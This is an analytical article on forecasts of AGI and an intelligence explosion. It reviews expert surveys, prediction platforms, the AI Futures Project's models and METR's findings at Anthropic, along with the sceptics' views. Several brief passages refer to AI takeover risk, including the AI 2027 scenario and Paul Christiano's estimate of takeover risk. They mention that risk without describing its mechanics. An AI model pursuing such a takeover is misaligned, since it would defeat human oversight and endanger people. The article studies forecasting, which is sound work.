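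But the lag can't explain flat figures forever. Williams describes a view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, rather than taking decades as electricity did. If AI companies built a superintelligence and sold it freely, and the economy still grew by 3% a year for the next ten years, that view would be wrong about the economy.

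## What do surveys of experts say, and how reliable are they?

Interest rates are only weak evidence of what savers expect from AI. Surveys are more direct, and in them thousands of AI researchers have said when they expect machines to outperform humans. The dates by which different groups see a 50% chance of this range from 2030 to 2116, depending on who answered and how the question was worded. Nearly all of these dates are for human-level AI. Few surveys have asked about an intelligence explosion, and most of those asked whether it would happen rather than when.

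### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events.

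Its latest forecasts for AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), date from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happens. To count as AGI, a system on sale to customers has to do two things:

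- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

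The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. Someone who held all the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and would reach 50% only in about 2057.

The date also depends on what the panel will call AGI. People may disagree about the label, as they did over Altman's claim, so a majority might not recognise AGI until years after the first system met the definition.

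An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report and the post. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of a share.

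### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of about 15%.

Some respondents forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

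| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, although it should have been no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too.

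This is probably partly because people think about adoption when they picture a whole occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that the machines could exist. If specialists reviewing the survey read the question this way, many respondents may have too.

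A job is also easier to imagine than "every task". Picturing a surgeon or a primary school teacher soon brings to mind things a machine might struggle with, whereas "every task" suggests few particular difficulties. And because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random fraction of respondents, few people had to reconcile the two answers. The 69-year gap therefore shows that many researchers had no settled view of either date, not that they expect a delay of that length between the two milestones.

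Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and combined the two questions into a single estimate, since both concern human-level performance. He also objected to reporting only the earlier date. Most news coverage of the 2023 survey gave 2047, and readers who saw only that date would have thought the researchers much more confident of human-level AI by mid-century than their answers to both questions justify.

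Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. People asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates. For example, a researcher with only a vague opinion might say, when asked for a year, that the chance will reach 50% in 25 years. If asked for the chance within 20 years, the same researcher might cautiously say 25%. Assuming the chance is the same every year, that answer implies it will take 48 years to reach 50%, almost twice as long.

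Analysts calculated the 2047 date by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaging the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps require judgement. The average also does not show how widely individual answers differ.

Comparisons between survey waves are more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions the same. The even-odds date for AI to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 wave, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and had barely moved by 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included ChatGPT's release, that date moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts also expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the two samples differ somewhat, but that alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large shift.

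The LEAP experts surveyed in 2026 gave a later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023, even though LEAP's milestone looks easier and AI had improved enormously in between. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, and an AI can meet it while failing at a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. Either the two groups think differently about AI, or a difference of a few years between two such surveys means very little.

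### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. Its members forecast when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that their median forecast was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, so the expected wait fell from 33 years to eight.

Metaculus counts a system as general AI only if it can pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions. The exam and the programming problems are no longer very difficult for AI, so the forecast date now depends mostly on the Turing test and the robot. Neither matters for AI research, so an intelligence explosion could begin before any system passes all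 four tests.

The advantage of such a platform is that members can revise their forecasts at any time and have a reason to care about being right. But a member who predicts 2033 gets no feedback for years. Members also choose whether to join, and people who expect AI to change the world soon are probably more interested in forecasting it.

In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey gave 2047. That survey dates from 2023, so the gap reflects the timing of the forecasts as well as differences in who made them.

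These two large shifts toward earlier dates suggest that forecasters used to underestimate AI. They don't show that current forecasts are also too late, because one surprise, the arrival of capable chatbots, could account for much of both shifts. If forecasters had used all the evidence available to them, their next revision would be as likely to move the date later as earlier.

### What researchers think about an intelligence explosion

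AI Impacts asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and a feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level.

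These answers mean that a date for human-level AI can't serve as a date for a singularity. The median respondent gave the argument a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case superintelligence might follow decades later or not at all. AI Impacts also asked when AI researchers' jobs could be automated, which matters more for an intelligence explosion than when AI can do every task. More people skipped that question than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

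The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey wave in which LEAP asked about the steps by which AI might cause an explosion in its own capabilities, including its effects on research and on companies' hiring. These questions are more useful than asking for one distant date, because events will test some of the answers within a year or two.

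In the 2026 wave, panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave an 11% chance to a 10, which would be close to a singularity, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Most expected something more like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

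Interviews reveal more of the experts' reasoning than surveys do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, outside experts will be basing their forecasts on models well behind the best ones.

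Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, but larger surveys also find concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. However, someone could support that policy while thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely or far away.

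### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but many of the same groups also made short-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
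| What will the best 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | About 3 hours (most LEAP panelists) | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| What will OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue be at the end of 2026? | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| What share of work tasks will people do with AI's help by the end of 2025? | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In the first row, which comes from AI Impacts' most recent wave, researchers expected to wait about 29 years, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in under two. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, when they gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium problems by 2040.

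Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while experts had underestimated it somewhat less. His own forecasts were higher than most people's but often still too low. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

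This may also explain why superforecasters did so badly. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but underestimates the pace of change when a trend has just sped up. They seem to have learned from their mistake, since their dates for AGI in the 2026 wave were slightly earlier than the experts'.

The forecasts of time horizons in that wave went out of date almost immediately. When the wave opened, the best horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

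The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast for the end of 2026. The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4, about 1.2 doublings, in eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is another 1.2 doublings, so the same pace would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they answered each question without checking it against the other. Superforecasters said 2028, which is more consistent with their other answer.

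AI may already have passed the eight-hour mark. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the week-long tasks that METR reported in November imply a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio is still about five, the best models' 80% horizon is roughly eight hours. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then, but AI seems to have taken about six months to reach a milestone that experts expected around 2030.

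The forecasters' record is not as bad as it looks. All these forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get nearly every question wrong in the same direction, which is closer to one large mistake than to a dozen independent ones. The forecasters were also right about the economy, where most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. LEAP's definition of AGI covers whole occupations and the cost of employing AI, so forecasters who were wrong about mathematics tests are not necessarily as wrong about AGI.

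Still, the errors are a good reason to think the surveys' dates are more likely too late than too early. Even the newest LEAP forecasts were made before the autumn's proofs, METR's longer tasks and METR's findings at Anthropic.

### Who answers, and what they have to gain

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, which would bias the results if their opinions differed from those of respondents. AI Impacts tried to prevent such bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people to answer. It also compared respondents with a large number of non-respondents and found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to answer. Those who did answer expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

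A bigger limitation is that most AI researchers don't study the future of AI. Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the survey took about 15 minutes. Someone can be an expert in computer vision without being good at forecasting AI progress. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

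People who think about the question a lot give much earlier dates, but they are an unusual group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a forecasting survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for the same milestone. About three-quarters of the forecasting survey's respondents claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The survey can't show whether they expected AI soon because they had studied the evidence or became interested in AI because they already expected it soon.

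Other professions can be just as confident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. They are experts in security, but their answers are probably better evidence of what people in policy believe than of what AI will do.

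People who work at AI companies have access to unreleased models, but they also gain if investors and customers believe that AGI is near. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18. Their short-term forecasts are therefore still useful, but the predicted times should be multiplied by up to three. Nobody knows whether the same adjustment works for forecasts of superintelligence, since nobody has been able to test one.

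A company's interests can also affect whom it surveys. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of scientists enrolled in OpenAI's plan for academic researchers, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three have ties to OpenAI, but the choice of respondents matters more here, because scientists who thought AI useless were unlikely to enroll.

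In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP results that included superforecasters' views on when AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than its full report did. Good Judgment also has a financial interest, because it sells superforecasters' services and would lose business if AI replaced them. Its objection could still be fair, and readers can check it by comparing the summary with the report.

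### Collections of predictions

AIMultiple, a technology research company, has published an analysis of thousands of predictions about AGI and the singularity. A survey of 2,778 people may be more reliable despite its smaller size, because its respondents come from a defined group and answer the same question at about the same time, while a collection includes whatever predictions its compiler found.

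Few people publish their own dates, so a collection of thousands of predictions must come mainly from combining surveys. Anyone who answered the AI Impacts survey in both 2022 and 2023 is counted twice, and their older answer stays in the total even if they have changed their mind. The collection also mixes milestones. If it includes both the 2047 forecast for tasks and the 2116 forecast for occupations, its overall median depends on how many people were asked each question.

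Surveying more experts would not remove the effect of question wording. In a random sample, increasing the number of answers from 2,778 to 8,000 would reduce the margin of error on a percentage from about 1.9 points to 1.1. That improvement is trivial compared with a 69-year gap caused by wording.

Collections of individual predictions can also be skewed, because people mostly remember the bold ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September, five of its eleven predictions had reached their deadlines, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were all too early, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Todd found the opposite error in the forecasts he checked. Both results can be correct,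 because the ledger covers predictions that attracted attention, and forecasts of steady progress rarely do.

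## Why do forecasters draw different dates from the same evidence?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the world's best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Later that month Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Both forecasts came out after METR published its report on Anthropic. Unlike most people who answer surveys, these forecasters have explained their reasoning at length, so readers can see where they disagree.

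### From a scenario to a model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover but few had worked out in detail what it would look like.

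*AI 2027* describes AGI arriving in 2027, the year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

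The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained about several newspaper articles on the update, including one in the Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". According to the passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, some reporters had confused the likeliest year with the median, comparing the old likeliest year with the new median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

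There had been a real delay, though. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. It now estimated that AI's help at the end of 2025 was only about what the scenario had assumed at the start.

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In November 2026 the group shifted its focus to the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows the medians of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the group's most bullish member.

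| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly harder than Automated Coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 | |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as indicators |
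| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

### Why the group stopped relying on time horizons

Until the summer of 2026, the model used METR's time horizons to predict the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two changes that brought Kokotajlo's date forward. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

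A simple extrapolation shows how much this matters. Suppose the best 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. The milestone arrives two years sooner, and nine months of that come just from lowering the requirement, which was a judgement and not a measurement. (The model's own dates are earlier because it also allows for AI speeding up research.)

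By August the group had concluded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

Their new favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumed that it grows exponentially:

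months until Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at 5 months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

One advantage is that the endpoint matters much less. The full model set U at 32 instead of 20, which delays the milestone by only three and a half months. The starting point and the doubling time matter much more, and both are disputed. Based on one of METR's trials, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, whereas Anthropic's staff had given a geometric mean of 4 in April. Their surveys also implied a doubling time of about two months, which the group lengthened to 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview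 was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

The formula gives these dates for an uplift of 20, starting from August 2026:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

So uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can move the date by nearly two years with the faster doubling time and by about two and a half years with the slower one.

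The group's third indicator was revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extended this curve and guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on things such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

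All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He had chosen his estimates before calculating the results, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The authors acknowledged that they might still have subconsciously favored their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his estimates.

Forecasters disagreed even when they used the same model. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland pushed his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland's forecast also covered a wide range, with a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

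### The update of November 2026

The forecasters all moved their dates because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

This matches the earlier calculation from METR's main estimate of 1.9, which gave 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same result, 2^0.8 = 1.74.

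Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The authors calculated that this was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
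|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulated histories that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and judging experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much research uplift each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
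| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. Filtering keeps only histories to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and in those histories AI tends to be already so advanced that it needs only a few more months. If the model gave the truth such a low probability, it may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. The date also moved later when the authors required the histories to match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 as well. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

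Research taste is a weak point too. In the typical filtered history, AI's taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. Halstead had mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on verifiable tasks. On the TASTE benchmark, whose tasks are not verifiable in this way, the newest models did no better than chance. If AI's taste on open-ended questions is that poor, the straight line starts too high.

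The other methods extrapolate more cautiously, and most ignore the extra speed-up that further automation would bring. But several of them use figures from Anthropic or its staff, so they are less independent than they look. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one date in the table is too early.

The group judged overall that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Its members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The authors want such a slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align an AI of this kind.

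They also had doubts about their evidence. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They said self-reports might be too bullish and the five-month lead depended on METR being right. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) pointed out that the public version of METR's report left out the evidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

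The November update depends heavily on METR's figures, and METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up were only a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.24, and most of the reason for the update would disappear.

### Others who moved their dates

Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global risks, asks its members when an AI system will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In an earlier forecast, their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, and the middle one was 2031. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that Sentinel's date had moved to about 2028. In a small group, a few members can move the middle forecast by several years when they change their minds, so the shift is probably less dramatic than it sounds.

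Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), though he spoke as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down, and thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

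These forecasts are closer together than they appear in headlines. If the annual chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028, close to Sentinel's date. By the end of 2027 it would be about 37%, near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range. Cotra also calculated that naively extrapolating METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds.

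The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a somewhat different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come in 2027. He based this partly on METR's report, but also on AI's progress in mathematics and other verifiable fields. He expects similar progress in AI research. Whether that happens depends on how much of AI research is verifiable.

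Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warned that people were predicting dates for different events. Some mean the arrival of an AI with a certain ability, others its effects on the physical world, and others the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That moment could come before most people notice anything unusual.

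### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected. He summarised their main difference as how likely they think it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

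Erdil said the disagreement was mostly about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. In this scenario, the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and it might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. He led the study described earlier that tried to measure the returns to research, and most of its estimates could not rule out either an explosion or a fizzle.

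Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will automate the whole AI research process in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happens, he thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a great deal. He thinks this faster progress would quickly solve problems such as AI's need for far more training data than people require.

Forecasters can agree about the present and still reach very different estimates because the forecast has two steps. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of full automation before 2029 at 75%. If one thinks there is a 70% chance that automation then leads to an intelligence explosion in time, the combined chance is about 53%. If the other puts the chance of that second step at 25%, the combined chance is about 19%. METR's report is mainly evidence about the first step, so it may not bring their estimates much closer together.

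Erdil's median of 2040 is also for a different endpoint, full automation, which goes well beyond automating AI research. He is fairly optimistic about AI in the short term. By the end of 2027, he expects it to beat any video game sold on Steam, the online games store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men thought even a 20% chance of an explosion was high enough to need a plan.

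### The sceptics

Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to AGI soon, because he thinks they lack reliable reasoning and a sound model of the world. He has not given a single arrival date, but he has bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that by the end of 2027 AI will not be able to do eight of the ten tasks mentioned earlier. One of the ten is to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. AI did this for the proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Others, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books, look much further away.

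Marcus could win this bet even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because AI research does not require writing good books. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher produced superintelligence within months, as Kokotajlo expects, Marcus would lose soon afterwards.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because firms have to change how they work, and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They don't give a date for superintelligence, which they consider an unhelpful concept.

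METR's finding is about how fast one company invents and trains models, so it is little evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of adoption. But their argument is weaker against an intelligence explosion than against a sudden economic explosion, since an AI company can adopt its own models overnight. They reply that AI has to learn much of what it needs from use in the real world, where progress is slow. This is plausible for driving or medicine, but less so for improving the code that trains an AI model.

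In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed. Both sides accepted that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

| Forecaster | Endpoint | Forecast | Evidence trusted most | Assumption that drives the date | What should change their mind |
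|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI caused most of the speed-up, and nobody slows down | Progress at Anthropic returning to its old pace |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | Recent progress inside AI companies | Automated research accelerates quickly, and nobody slows down | Automated research bringing only a modest speed-up |
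| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | About 2028 | Members' combined judgement | Varies between members | A year of progress slower than most members expect |
| Erdil | Explosion beyond human experts; full automation | About 20% before 2029; median 2040 | Evidence on whether better software can sustain the loop | Compute and data limit what software can do | Years of progress in months without much more compute |
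| Marcus | AI as good as the best experts at everything | Not by the end of 2027 | Errors and gaps in current systems | Current methods lack something essential | AI doing eight of the ten tasks |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Decades | Adoption and reliability in real use | People and institutions set the pace | Firms quickly handing over work where mistakes are costly |

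### Who has been right so far?

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in unusual detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each measurable prediction with what had happened and calculated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August they had raised that figure to between 70% and 90%.

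Some of the scenario's predictions were much too fast, and others were too slow. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company.

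In the scenario, the final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At the graded pace of 65% of the scenario's speed, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, which means late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it about a year later than that because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

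A single grade depends on how one averages, and it leaves out big differences between predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's effect on research, which matters most for the scenario, had reached only 17% of the prediction. A member of the project replied that AI companies' revenue, which does measure whether AI is useful to someone, had since overtaken the prediction.

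The criticism was fair when it was made. But if METR is right, the prediction that was furthest behind at the start of 2026 was five months ahead by November. A reversal that fast is one reason to wonder whether the group's earlier estimates of AI's effect were too low, METR's estimate is too high, or both.

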